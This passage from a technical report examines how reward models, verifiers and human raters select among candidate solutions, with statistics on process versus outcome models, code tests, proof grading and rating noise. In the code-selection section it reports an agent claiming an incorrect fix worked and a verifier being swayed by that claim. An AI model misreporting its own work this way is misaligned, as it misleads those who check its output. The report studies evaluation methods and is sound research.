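| Standard process model | Yes | No | 69.1% |
| CRM | Yes | No | 72.1% |
| CRM with outcome labels | Yes | Yes | 73.4% |
| OVM | No | Yes | 73.9% |
| RSP, outcome labels only | No | Yes | 74.2% |
| RSP | Yes | Yes | 74.4% |

CRM models the first mistake in a solution and treats everything after it as invalid. RSP, the paper's own method, allows for recovery. For each step, it estimates the probability that the step breaks a valid solution and the probability that it repairs an invalid one. It then updates the probability that the solution is valid so far:

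new validity = old validity × (1 − break) + (1 − old validity) × repair

Suppose the validity is 0.95 and the next step probably contains a mistake, with a break probability of 0.8 and a repair probability of 0.1. The validity falls to about 0.20. If the following step corrects the mistake, with a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.7, the validity rises to about 0.75. Without the repair terms, it would be about 0.18. Each value depends on the ones before it, so a label on the final answer also helps train the estimates for earlier steps.

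Adding outcome labels to CRM raises accuracy from 72.1% to 73.4%, and RSP reaches 74.4%. These gains are weak evidence for combining step and outcome labels, because OVM, which has no step labels, beats the version of CRM that has both. RSP loses only 0.2 points without its step labels, or one problem in 500, so outcome labels alone provide nearly all of its ten-point gain over a single attempt.

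Adding outcome labels to CRM also gives it more training examples, so the kind of label may not explain the whole 1.3-point gain. The outcome-only models may also have received some indirect information about the reasoning, because a language model had filtered the outcome-labelled data to remove cases where a solution's answer and its reasoning seemed to disagree.

On one generator, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the standard process model scored 46.0%, compared with 51.6% for a single attempt with no selection and 62.4% for OVM. One possible reason is that reasoning models often make a mistake and then correct it, while PRM800K's labels stop at the first mistake, so a process model trained on those labels sees few examples of successful recovery.

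### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An answer key can hide the advantage of a process model. Suppose six of ten candidates reach the right answer, four through sound reasoning and two through mistakes that cancel out. An outcome model that picks any of the six is always marked correct, although a third of its picks contain faulty reasoning. A process model that picks only the four sound solutions gets the same score. It can even score lower when the only right answers in a pool come from faulty reasoning, because a good process model may reject them.

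RSP's results on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the mistakes in a solution, suggest that best-of-N accuracy can hide differences in this ability. Removing the step labels lowered RSP's ProcessBench score from 65.8 to 56.2 but lowered its best-of-N accuracy by only 0.2 points. Removing the outcome labels instead lowered the ProcessBench score to 58.3, so finding mistakes depended on both kinds of label.

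ProcessBench measures a related skill, though, not the quality of the selected solutions. Measuring that directly requires checking every step of the solution each selector picks, which Uesato and colleagues did for 200 right answers per method. Combining their two error rates shows that the vote gave both a right answer and no wrong step on about 69% of problems, compared with 81% for the outcome model and 83% for the process model. The process model's lead over the outcome model is 1.4 points on this measure, which is twice its lead on final answers but still small. The step marks are also uncertain. Depending on whether one or both raters had to find a mistake, the rate of wrong steps behind right answers ranged from 0.6% to 8.3% for the outcome model and from 0.5% to 6.5% for the process model.

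The outcome model did so well because its predictions agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it had trained on. Perhaps sound arithmetic is easier to learn than the combinations of mistakes that lead to a right answer. Uesato and colleagues caution that the effect may be specific to GSM8K.

On harder mathematics, Lightman and colleagues found that right answers from wrong reasoning did weaken an outcome model. They trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions and changed only the labels, using their large process model instead of people to label the steps. One outcome model learned from the answer key, and another from stricter labels that counted a solution as correct only if the large process model accepted every step. The stricter labels produced a noticeably better selector, and step labels produced a better one still. Outcome training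 therefore suffered both because some bad solutions matched the answer key and because even accurate labels for whole solutions did not show where the mistakes were. The experiment assumes that the large process model is a reasonable substitute for human labellers.

Checking the steps matters most when someone will use the reasoning, such as a student learning from a worked solution. Proofs can only be judged by their steps, so experts have to grade the argument itself.

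### Running tests on code

A program's outcome is what it does when it runs. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified use hidden tests to decide whether a patch fixes a software issue. A selector that could run those tests would be an oracle, but a realistic one has to rely on the project's existing tests and new tests that a model writes from the issue description.

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with a learned verifier. Its coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, made 26 attempts at each of the benchmark's 500 issues. The test-based selector kept the patches that did best on the existing tests, then ranked them by how many newly written tests they passed. The learned verifier read each attempt, including the agent's commentary, and estimated the probability that it was correct.

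| Selector | Issues solved | Approximate recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 34.4% | 0% |
| Learned verifier | 42.8% | 28% |
| Tests | 43.7% | 31% |
| Tests and learned verifier | 51.0% | 55% |
| Oracle | 64.4% | 100% |

The recovery rates are approximate because the single-attempt figure may differ slightly from the average of the 26 attempts. The learned verifier alone did slightly worse than the tests, but adding it to the tests solved another 7.3% of the issues, so it contributed information that the tests lacked.

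The two selectors had different weaknesses. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the generated tests distinguished the top-ranked correct patches from the top-ranked incorrect ones, so many patches had equal scores. A few tests passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones. The learned verifier rarely produced ties but relied partly on the agent's account of its work. When it could read only the final patch, its score fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. In one incorrect attempt, the passages the verifier attended to most included the agent's claim that the fix worked.

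The combined selector keeps only the attempts that the learned verifier rates highest, ranks them by their test results, and breaks ties with the verifier's score. Restricting the tests to the highest-rated attempts accounts for 1.2 points of the result, perhaps because it limits the damage from misleading tests.

A selector has less room to improve the results of more capable agents. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) used the method of Kwok and colleagues to have two newer models each judge three of their own attempts at each issue. MiniMax-M2.7 rose from 75.5% to 75.9%, with an oracle score of 82.2%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 72.6% to 74.3%, with an oracle score of 80.6%. The recovery rates are about 6% and 21%, and MiniMax-M2.7's gain is smaller than the variation between runs. This comparison had no test-based selector, so it does not show whether tests would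 have helped more.

### A verifier that solves the problem itself

In the pool of five solutions from the start of the report, a second model could work out that the answer is 15 and pick C or E without reading the reasoning. If it solves 80% of such problems, it will look like a good judge of solutions, even though a developer could have used its answers directly.

*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tests for this by running each verifier twice. In one run, it chooses among the candidates. In the other, it answers the same questions without seeing them. The difference is the Selection Increment:

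Selection Increment = accuracy when choosing − accuracy when solving alone

Qwen3.5-27B generated eight candidate answers to each of 1,837 multiple-choice questions about videos from the Video-Holmes benchmark. A random pick was right 55.6% of the time, a majority vote 58.9% and the oracle 78.8%. Each verifier received a selection of frames from the video before it answered.

| Verifier | Solving alone | Choosing | Selection Increment |
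|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27.7% | 56.4% | +28.7 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 32.5% | 51.8% | +19.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 39.7% | 57.3% | +17.6 |
| InternVL3-38B | 47.7% | 58.6% | +10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 62.0% | +7.9 |

As the verifiers got better at solving the questions, the increment shrank. This is mostly a result of the subtraction. Accuracy when solving alone varies by 26 points across the table and accuracy when choosing by only 10, so the verifiers that solve worst get the largest increments. (Qwen3.5-27B's increment is also too high, because a limit on its output cut off many of its attempts to solve the questions.)

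A small increment therefore doesn't mean a verifier is weak. GPT-5.6 Sol has the smallest increment in the table, yet it is the only verifier there that beats the vote. A model that already solves many of the questions has less to gain from seeing other answers.

A verifier can have a large increment and still choose badly. Phi-3.5-Vision gained 19.3 points from the candidates, but picking one at random would have gained 23.1. Its choices were also biased towards options near the start of the list, although the study found that this bias does not fully explain its poor results.

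The increment is more useful for finding out where a good result comes from. On TempCompass, another video benchmark, the verifier Muse Spark 1.1 scored 87.2% when choosing among candidate answers, 8 points above the vote, but 88.3% when solving the problems alone. A developer would have done better to use the verifier's own answers. The fair baseline for a verifier is therefore the higher of the vote's score and the verifier's score when solving alone. By that standard, Muse Spark 1.1 added nothing on TempCompass, while GPT-5.6 Sol added 3.1 points on Video-Holmes.

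Even those 3.1 points may come partly from solving the problem rather than selecting an answer. A verifier sometimes returns an answer that none of the candidates gave, and the usual scoring counts a correct one as a successful selection. When the study counted only answers from the candidate pool, GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over the vote fell to 1.8 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

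A trained reward model returns a score and cannot answer the question, so researchers can't calculate its Selection Increment directly. The closest equivalent is to have its underlying language model solve each problem, then pick a candidate with the same answer, or use the vote if no candidate matches. If the reward model's picks are no more accurate than these, its training has added little to what the language model could already do. Like a vote, this control works only for answers that a computer can match.

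## What does a human upper bound measure?

When people provide the evaluation labels, as they usually must for proofs and open-ended text, researchers may compare a reward model's picks with a "human" upper bound. That phrase can refer to two procedures, only one of which gives a bound.

To compute a human-label oracle, researchers have people score every candidate, then average the highest score in each pool over the prompts. Because the same scores choose the candidate and evaluate it, no selector can do better on those labels, however poor the labels are. Suppose a rater scored each of 16 essays by rolling a die. The highest of the 16 rolls would average 5.94 and a random pick 3.5. The rolls have nothing to do with the essays, so no reward model could beat 3.5 except by luck, and none of the apparent headroom of 2.44 points is recoverable.

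A human selector reads the candidates and picks one, which other people then label. The selector can misjudge the candidates, so a reward model might do better, and human selection is therefore not a ceiling. In the die example, the first rater's picks would average only 3.5 on a second rater's rolls. Human selection is still a useful comparison because it shows what a developer would gain by asking a person to choose.

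### ProofGrader and its human oracle

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProofGrader, a language model judge that scores mathematical proofs from 0 to 7, the scale that major competitions use. It runs OpenAI's o3 five times on each proof and takes the median score. Each run receives a reference solution and a marking scheme that lists which steps earn points.

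For the selection test, o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 competition problems from 2025. Three experts shared the scoring of the 464 proofs, on a scale from 0 to 7. For each problem, two experts independently scored 8 of the 16 proofs and discussed any difference of more than one point. The test's two reference lines were the pool's average score (the mean baseline) and the highest expert score in the pool (the human oracle).

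| Selector | Average expert score with 16 candidates |
|---|---|
| Binary evaluator | 2.48 |
| ProofGrader | 4.14 |
| Human oracle | 4.62 |

The binary evaluator is o3 instructed to mark each proof only as correct or incorrect, so it cannot rank proofs that get the same mark. Ma and colleagues also tested two selectors that compare proofs in pairs, a knockout and a tournament of all 120 possible pairs. Both beat the mean baseline but did worse than ProofGrader.

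The oracle's picks earned 134 points over the 29 problems and ProofGrader's earned 120. Picking a zero-point proof instead of a full-mark one on two problems would explain the 14-point gap.

No expert acted as a selector in this experiment, so it does not show that ProofGrader is on par with experts at this task, as Ma and colleagues describe it. The 4.62 comes from using the same expert scores both to choose the proofs and to grade them. An expert who picked proofs for other experts to grade would probably score lower, and could score above or below 4.14. The oracle is also limited to o3's proofs, whereas a person who copied out a correct reference solution should score 7.

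### Where the 78% starts

The paper's headline result is that ProofGrader closes 78% of the gap between the binary evaluator and the human oracle:

(4.14 − 2.48) / (4.62 − 2.48) = 1.66 / 2.14 = 78%

This percentage is measured from another selector's score instead of a random pick's, so it is not a recovery rate. A worse starting selector would raise the percentage without any improvement in ProofGrader. If the binary evaluator had scored 1.00, for example, ProofGrader would have closed 87% of the gap.

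Calculating a recovery rate requires the mean baseline, which Ma and colleagues plot as a curve but do not list with the other three scores. It can be roughly estimated from their main dataset, ProofBench, which contains one o3 proof for each of 29 problems from 2025 competitions, probably the same problems. Those proofs have an average score of 2.79. With that baseline, the recovery rate is (4.14 − 2.79) / (4.62 − 2.79), or about 74%.

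An average based on one proof per problem is noisy, and could easily be off by 0.4 if scores for the same problem have a standard deviation of 2 points. The true pool average is probably below 2.79, because the binary evaluator scored 2.48 and is unlikely to be worse than chance. The conclusion about ProofGrader depends little on the exact average, since its recovery rate would be 82% with a pool average of 2.0 and 70% with an average of 3.0. The binary evaluator would have recovered only about 18% of the headroom even with a pool average of 2.0.

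### Two ceilings from the same proofs

The ceiling also depends on the scale of the labels. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) reused these proofs and counted a proof as correct if it scored at least 6. 14 of the 29 problems had a correct candidate, so the oracle succeeds on 48% of them.

On the 0–7 scale, the oracle also earns points on the other 15 problems by picking the highest-scoring flawed proof. Its picks on the 14 solvable problems earned between 84 and 98 of the 134 points, so the other 15 picks earned between 36 and 50, or roughly 2.4 to 3.3 points each. Some of the headroom on this scale comes from choosing the best of several failed proofs, which is of little use to someone who needs a valid one.

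The difference affects which selector looks best. When Mahdavi and colleagues repeated the test with two other models as judges, 0–7 grading beat binary grading on the average score but had no consistent advantage in finding correct proofs. They conclude that the finer scale is better at finding the best incorrect proof. They also averaged 32 judgements per proof, which turns yes-or-no verdicts into a graded score and may have removed many of the ties that Ma and colleagues blame for the binary evaluator's poor result. The test's 29 problems are too few to settle the question, since a single problem changes the success rate by 3.4 percentage points.

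### How rating errors raise the oracle

Human scores contain errors, so picking the highest one overstates quality, just as it does with a reward model's scores. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose each label is the candidate's true quality plus a random error, and that both follow normal distributions and are unrelated. Within a pool, true quality has a standard deviation of σ_q and the errors have a standard deviation of σ_e. The reliability of the labels is the share of their variance that comes from true quality:

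R = σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)

Let *c* be the average value of the highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.77 for N = 16. Let ρ be the within-prompt correlation between the reward model's scores and true quality, and assume that the reward model's errors are unrelated to the rater's. The gains over a random pick are as follows, with figures for σ_q = σ_e = 1 (so R = 0.5) and ρ = 0.8.

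| Candidate picked | Gain in the rater's labels | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Highest label from one rater | c × σ_q / √R = 2.50 | c × σ_q × √R = 1.25 |
| Highest reward score | c × σ_q × ρ = 1.41 | c × σ_q × ρ = 1.41 |
| Highest true quality | c × σ_q = 1.77 | c × σ_q = 1.77 |

The labels vary more than true quality does, with a standard deviation of √2 in this example, so the highest of 16 labels is on average 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50 above the pool average. Because R is 0.5, half of that gap reflects quality and half is error, so the rater's pick is on average 1.25 better than a random one.

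The reward model's pick is 1.41 better, so it beats the rater's. Yet measured against the human-label oracle, the reward model appears to recover only 1.41 / 2.50, or 57% of the headroom, although it gains 80% as much as a perfect selector would. Even the perfect selector would appear to recover only 71%. Two rules follow for any pool size, because *c* cancels:

apparent recovery rate = ρ × √R

the reward model beats a single rater if ρ > √R

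The pool average doesn't have this problem, because the rater's positive and negative errors cancel. The reward model's measured gain is also right on average, as long as the model's errors are unrelated to the rater's. Of the three scores in the recovery rate, only the oracle's is inflated.

The oracle in the ProofGrader test is probably inflated too, but by an unknown amount. When two experts scored the same ProofBench proof, their scores differed by more than one point 12.5% of the time. In the selection test, half of the proofs had only one grader. Scores from a single grader probably contain larger errors, so those proofs are more likely to reach the top of a pool by mistake. If the reliability within these pools were 0.8, a perfect selector would appear to recover 89% of the headroom, and ProofGrader's estimated 74% would be about 83% of what was possible.

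### Right-or-wrong labels

Labeling errors also inflate the oracle's score on right-or-wrong tasks. Its success rate there is pass@N, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate, so a single incorrect candidate labeled as correct can make an unsolved problem look solved.

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs by six language models. Thirteen judges, all former participants in the International Mathematical Olympiad or finalists in their countries' selection for it, marked the proofs as correct or incorrect. For the selection experiments, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each of 152 hard problems. The judges marked all eight for 60 of these problems, which allowed a comparison with pass@n. For the rest, they marked only the proofs that a selector had picked, which is enough to compare selectors with each other but not to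 calculate the oracle's score.

o4-mini also acted as the selector. One method classified each proof as correct or incorrect, another scored it from 0 to 7, and two others ranked the proofs through pairwise comparisons. On the 60 fully marked problems, the ranking methods beat the others by about 10 points. Dekoninck and colleagues report an overall rise from 26% to 36% with standard methods and to 47% with ranking. Ranking's advantage seems to contradict Ma and colleagues, who found that scoring worked better than pairwise comparison. Mahdavi and colleagues tested both approaches on both sets of proofs and found that neither was consistently better.

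About 10% of the corpus had two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of those proofs. If each judge is wrong independently with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives p ≈ 5%, which is low for a single label but has a larger effect on pass@8. If all eight proofs of a problem are wrong, the chance that at least one is marked correct is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. If 60% of problems really had a correct proof, the measured pass@8 would be between 71% and 73%, depending on how many of the proofs were correct. The random baseline would change much less. If 26% of proofs were really correct, the judges would mark about 28% as correct.

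The 34% could be too low, because most disagreements arose when one judge overlooked a mistake in a proof, which suggests that wrong proofs were more likely than correct ones to be mislabeled. It could also be too high, because eight wrong proofs of the same problem may share a flaw that a judge either catches every time or misses every time. False positives would then be concentrated in a few problems, and fewer unsolved problems would look solved.

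### People as judges of single proofs

The same corpus also contains a human baseline that a model can beat. Dekoninck and colleagues use the 90.4% agreement between human judges as a baseline for marking proofs. On a test set of 292 proofs, GPT-5 agreed with the human labels 89.3% of the time with one judgement per proof and 90.8% with the majority of five judgements. The baseline compares one person's labels with another's, so it works like a human selector rather than an oracle.

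A judge can also score above the human upper bound. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge would agree with about 95% of them. Mahdavi and colleagues treat 90.4% as the human labellers' accuracy and conclude that the test set is too noisy to evaluate the strongest graders. The calculation above puts the labellers' accuracy closer to 95%, so GPT-5, at 90.8%, is about 4 points below what a perfect judge would score. Their conclusion hardly changes in practice, because GPT-5's score has a margin of error of 3.3 points.

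### Observed labels and true quality

A test of filtering training data shows how far the observed bound might be from the true one. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pool the responses to many prompts and keep the 30% with the highest scores. They note that sorting by the observed labels gives an upper bound on observed-label quality, not on true quality.

The experiment used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset of responses rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, with four responses per prompt and one annotator per response. Randomly selected responses had an average rating of 2.83. Six reward models selected responses with averages between 3.20 and 3.33, and picking the highest-rated response for each prompt gave 3.73. The reward models therefore appear to recover between 41% and 56% of the gap between random selection and selection by the annotators' ratings.

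Each response has only one rating, so reliability cannot be estimated from these ratings. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski use two stand-in values for it, 0.62 and 0.83. Putting these into the formulas above gives only a rough idea of the true quality of each selection, because ratings on a five-point scale do not follow a normal distribution.

| Selection | Reliability 0.62 | Reliability 0.83 |
|---|---|---|
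| Highest ratings, as observed | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Highest ratings, estimated true quality | 3.39 | 3.58 |
| Perfect selection, estimated true quality | 3.54 | 3.65 |
| Best reward model | 3.33 | 3.33 |

With the lower reliability, the best reward model comes within 0.06 points of the annotators' own selection, although it is 0.40 points below the apparent bound. With the higher reliability, it is 0.25 points below the annotators' selection.

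The recovery rates don't carry over to best-of-N, because filtering also requires comparing responses to different prompts. Subtracting an estimate of each prompt's average score can't change a best-of-N pick, but when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did this, the average rating of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Most of the apparent headroom came from how many responses the reward models kept from each prompt. After the best reallocation between prompts, ranking the responses to each prompt perfectly would have added at most 0.06 points. These estimates rely on the observed ratings, so rating errors inflate them too.

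### When the reward model shares the raters' errors

Independent errors make a good reward model look worse against the oracle. Shared errors have the opposite effect. If the raters and the reward model both overrate confident writing, for instance, the reward model gets credit for picking responses that are no better. Let κ be the within-prompt correlation between its scores and the raters' errors. Then

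apparent recovery rate = ρ × √R + κ × √(1 − R)

When reliability is 0.5, a reward model with ρ = 0.8 and no shared errors (κ = 0) appears to recover 57% of the headroom. A model with ρ = 0.6 and κ = 0.5 makes worse picks but appears to recover 78%.

ProofGrader could have shared some errors with the experts who graded the proofs, because both used the same marking schemes, written by another language model, and the experts could consult an optional AI judgement before scoring. Ma and colleagues tested the effect of the schemes on ProofBench by giving different ones to a single-run version of ProofGrader. Its average error rose from 0.96 points to between 1.16 and 1.20, so sharing a scheme helped it match the experts' scores. Its rank correlation with the experts within each problem, which matters more for selection, went from 0.50 to 0.52 with one new set of schemes and to 0.46 with another.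 The shared scheme may therefore have had little effect on which proofs it picked.

Dekoninck and colleagues took more care over this problem. Their judges normally saw o4-mini's summary of possible issues in each proof, but not in the selection experiments, where o4-mini chose the proofs.

### Selecting with one rater and scoring with another

The simplest remedy is Shah and Li's splitting method, with two people in place of repeated calls to a judge. Rater A picks the candidate, rater B evaluates it, and they then swap roles. If their errors are independent, B's label for A's pick is right on average. In the example with 16 candidates, A's pick would gain 2.50 on A's labels but 1.25 on B's. The reward model's pick would gain 1.41 on either, so the comparison on B's labels correctly shows the reward model ahead.

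This procedure turns the oracle into a human selector, so it no longer gives an upper bound. Under the normal model, however, the two results together do. One overstates the perfect selector's gain by a factor of 1/√R and the other understates it by a factor of √R, so multiplying them cancels the reliability:

√(2.50 × 1.25) = 1.77

That is an estimate of a perfect selector's gain, and it doesn't require knowing any candidate's true quality. It will be noisy with few prompts, and it includes any bias that both raters share.

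The method requires two independent sets of scores. Raters' scores are no longer independent once they have discussed their disagreements and agreed on a final score, so researchers should also keep and publish the original scores.

### Averaging several raters

Another remedy is to have several people rate every candidate. With k raters whose errors are independent, the reliability of the average is

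R_k = k × R / (1 + (k − 1) × R)

For the same 16 candidates and the same reward model, averaging has this effect:

| Raters per candidate | Oracle's gain in labels | True gain of the raters' pick | Reward model's apparent recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 57% |
| 2 | 2.16 | 1.44 | 65% |
| 4 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 72% |
| 8 | 1.87 | 1.66 | 75% |

With more raters, the oracle's gain falls towards 1.77 and the true gain of the raters' pick rises towards the same value. Two raters are enough to beat the reward model's pick, which gains 1.41. A claim that a reward model "beats humans" should therefore include how many people rated each candidate.

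Averaging raters' scores can make them much more reliable. For the validation set of HelpSteer2, the successor to HelpSteer, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski list a reliability of 0.71 for the average of three raters, while the formula gives only about 0.45 for a single rater. But averaging does not remove errors that all the raters make, such as overlooking the same gap in a proof.

### Reporting agreement within pools

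Researchers who can't afford a second rating for every candidate can collect second ratings for a sample of pools and report how well the raters agree. The most useful statistic is the correlation between two raters' scores for candidates in the same pool, which estimates R directly if the raters are equally reliable and make independent errors.

The share of scores within one point of each other is a poor substitute, because it depends on how many candidates are easy to grade. Ma and colleagues found that ProofGrader came within one point of the experts on 77.7% of the proofs in ProofBench, but on 93.1% of proofs by two weaker models. About 70% of the weaker models' proofs earned no points, and worthless proofs are easy to recognise. High agreement on such proofs is weak evidence that two experts would choose the same proof from a pool of good attempts.

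Agreement over a whole dataset can mislead for the same reason as an overall correlation. On the Open Proof Corpus test set, Mahdavi and colleagues tried a rule that marks a proof as incorrect if the problem contains the word "triangle". It marks any other proof as correct only if the proof contains a row of three dashes. The rule matched the human labels 65% of the time, partly because language models often fail at geometry and partly because OpenAI's models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often separate sections with dashes. In a pool of proofs for one geometry problem, the rule would mark every candidate as incorrect, so the selection would be random.

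## How well do people pick, and can a reward model do better?

Whether a reward model can pick better than people depends on how well people pick, and experiments on that have had mixed results. When two researchers picked the best of GPT-2's poems, readers could no longer reliably tell those poems from human ones. A researcher's picks from a pool of AI-generated research ideas also scored somewhat higher than a language model's picks. But experts' scores for such ideas did not predict well how the projects turned out, and hurried evaluators sometimes judged answers less accurately than chance.

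### Poems picked by people

In *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, Köbis and Mossink (2020) compared human selection with a random pick from the same outputs. They gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the first two lines of poems by professionals such as Maya Angelou and Hermann Hesse, and it generated several continuations of each. One group of participants read the continuations that the two researchers agreed were best, and another read continuations drawn at random. Participants saw each machine poem beside the professional one and earned money for correctly identifying which was which.

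Participants reliably recognised the randomly drawn poems as machine-written, but not the ones the researchers had picked. Human selection therefore helped poems pass for human work, which is not the same as being good. The researchers had also picked GPT-2's entries in an earlier experiment with amateur poets. Participants there identified the human poem 50.2% of the time, no better than guessing, but they preferred it in about 56% of pairs.

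Poems picked at random from a newer model can pass this test. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 readers each saw three human poems and three drawn at random from a model's output. They labelled 54% of the human poems and 52% of the model's poems as human. The GPT-2 result may therefore mostly show that people can discard obvious failures, which is easier than ranking good poems.

### Research ideas picked by a model and by a person

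Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared a human selector with a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 research ideas on each of seven topics in language processing, about 200 of them distinct per topic. It then ranked the ideas in a five-round tournament of pairwise comparisons, while Si separately picked the best ideas from the same pool. Other experts scored 49 ideas from each selector and 49 written by experts, without knowing the source of any idea.

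| Average score (1–10) | Expert-written ideas | Model's picks | Person's picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.86 | 5.62 | 5.78 |
| Excitement | 4.56 | 5.18 | 5.45 |
| Feasibility | 6.53 | 6.30 | 6.41 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.10 | 5.48 | 5.57 |
| Overall | 4.69 | 4.83 | 5.32 |

The person's picks scored higher than the model's on every measure, but only the overall difference of 0.49 is sizeable. The two sets share 17 ideas, which apparently kept the same reviews in both, since the review counts for the three sets add up to 337 but there were only 298 reviews. If so, the difference must come from the other 32 ideas in each set, where the person's lead is about 0.75 points. That is about 2.3 standard errors if scores vary as much among those ideas as in the full sets. This would be fairly strong evidence if overall score were the only measure, but it is weaker because this is the largest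 of five differences.

Si and colleagues included the first author's picks to better estimate the upper bound on the quality of AI ideas. The true bound could be higher, because a better selector might have found stronger ideas in the pool. Nobody scored the ideas that neither selector picked, so the recovery rate can't be calculated. Scoring another 49 ideas drawn at random from the pool would have shown whether the model's picks were better than chance.

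They may not have been much better. The model had picked the accepted paper 71.4% of the time when shown one accepted and one rejected conference paper, both rewritten as proposals. But it was only 53.3% accurate at separating the study's best-rated quarter of ideas from the worst-rated quarter, compared with 50% for guessing.

The experts did little better at predicting each other. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers into halves and ran a similar test, the halves agreed 56.1% of the time. The model had a slight advantage because its target was the average of all the reviews, which is less noisy than the average of half of them. Because the reviewers agreed so little, a selector could be much better at finding good ideas than these scores suggest.

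### When researchers carried out the ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) obtained a more demanding label by randomly assigning 43 researchers to carry out 24 AI ideas and 19 expert-written ones. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on their assigned idea and wrote a short paper, which new reviewers scored without knowing the source of the idea.

| Average score (1–10) | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after | Expert-written: before | Expert-written: after |
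|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more after execution than those of the expert-written ideas on all four measures. Their final scores were also lower on all four, although these differences are not statistically significant when each idea counts once. Scores before and after execution were weakly correlated in most cases, and for the AI ideas the correlation for excitement was moderately negative.

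So a selector that picks the proposals experts like best may not pick the ones that work. The follow-up compared AI ideas with expert-written ones. It did not compare the person's picks with the model's, so we don't know whether the person would still have been ahead.

In the original study, the experts' overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) but hardly with feasibility (0.10), which may be one reason for the poor predictions. Language models seem to have a different bias. Earlier work cited in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) found that their paper reviews focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty compared with expert reviews. A learned selector could therefore do worse than a person when judged by experts' scores but better when judged by results. The natural next step would be to train one directly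 on results, and *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists reward models for execution outcomes as an open problem.

### How often people agree with each other

Researchers often compare a reward model with people by measuring how often each agrees with a human labeller. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) is an early and unusually detailed example. The team trained labellers to choose the better of two short summaries of a Reddit post, then trained a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters on the choices. The table shows how often a labeller agreed with another labeller, with the majority of a small group of labellers, with the reward model and with a rule based on length.

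| Source of both summaries | Another labeller | Group of labellers | Reward model | Length rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B model | 68.6% | 74.4% | 70.8% | 54.4% |
| 6.7B model | 70.8% | 73.1% | 69.7% | 56.9% |
| 6.7B model trained on feedback | 60.4% | 66.0% | 62.3% | 55.8% |

The reward model agrees with a labeller about as often as a second labeller does, and a group of labellers does somewhat better. On summaries from the 1.3B model, the researchers agreed with a single labeller 77.7% of the time, with the reward model 78.0% of the time, and with a group of at least three labellers 84.4% of the time.

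A reward model and people can also make different mistakes even when their averages are similar. When labellers edited summaries to improve them, the reward model preferred the edited version 89.2% of the time if it was longer, close to the 88.6% for a second group of people. If the edited version was shorter, the reward model preferred it only 66.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% for people.

### Why agreement is not a ceiling

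Even if two people agree with each other only 69% of the time, a reward model might agree with people more often than that, because a perfect judge would agree with each person more often than they agree with each other, as with the judges of proofs. A reward model at 69% may therefore still have room to improve.

Agreement can be converted into selection skill under the normal model from the previous section. If R is the reliability of one labeller's judgements within a pool, two labellers agree on a pair with probability

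agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(R) / π

An agreement rate of 68.6% gives R = 0.55, so one labeller's picks would gain √R, or about 74%, of what a perfect selector gains over a random pick. Applying the formula to the reward model's 70.8% gives a correlation of 0.61 with a labeller's judgements. Dividing by √R gives a correlation of 0.82 with true quality, so the reward model's picks would gain about 82% of what a perfect selector gains.

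This does not prove that the reward model picks better than a labeller. The agreement rates have standard errors of almost 2 points, and on summaries from the 6.7B model the same calculation puts the labeller ahead, by 78% to 74%. The calculation also assumes that the reward model doesn't share the labellers' errors, which is doubtful because it learned from their choices.

Selection also depends on which pairs a judge gets wrong. Suppose the true order of four candidates is A, B, C, D. A judge who ranks them B, A, C, D gets five of the six pairs right but picks the wrong candidate. A judge who ranks them A, D, C, B gets only three pairs right, the average for guessing, yet picks the best candidate. Mistakes matter only if they change which candidate comes first, and even then they make little difference if the top candidates are almost equally good.

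Some disagreement also disappears when people take more care. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% when they discussed the comparisons. Discussion can lead people to agree through persuasion, but it can also reveal details that one person missed.

### When people are a sound upper bound

A reward model can't improve on a person's own choice when the goal is to satisfy that person and they have the time and knowledge to compare all the candidates. If someone is choosing among five drafts of their own wedding speech, the right draft is by definition the one they prefer after careful reading, and a reward model can at best pick the same one. It could do better than a friend choosing for them, because the friend may have different tastes.

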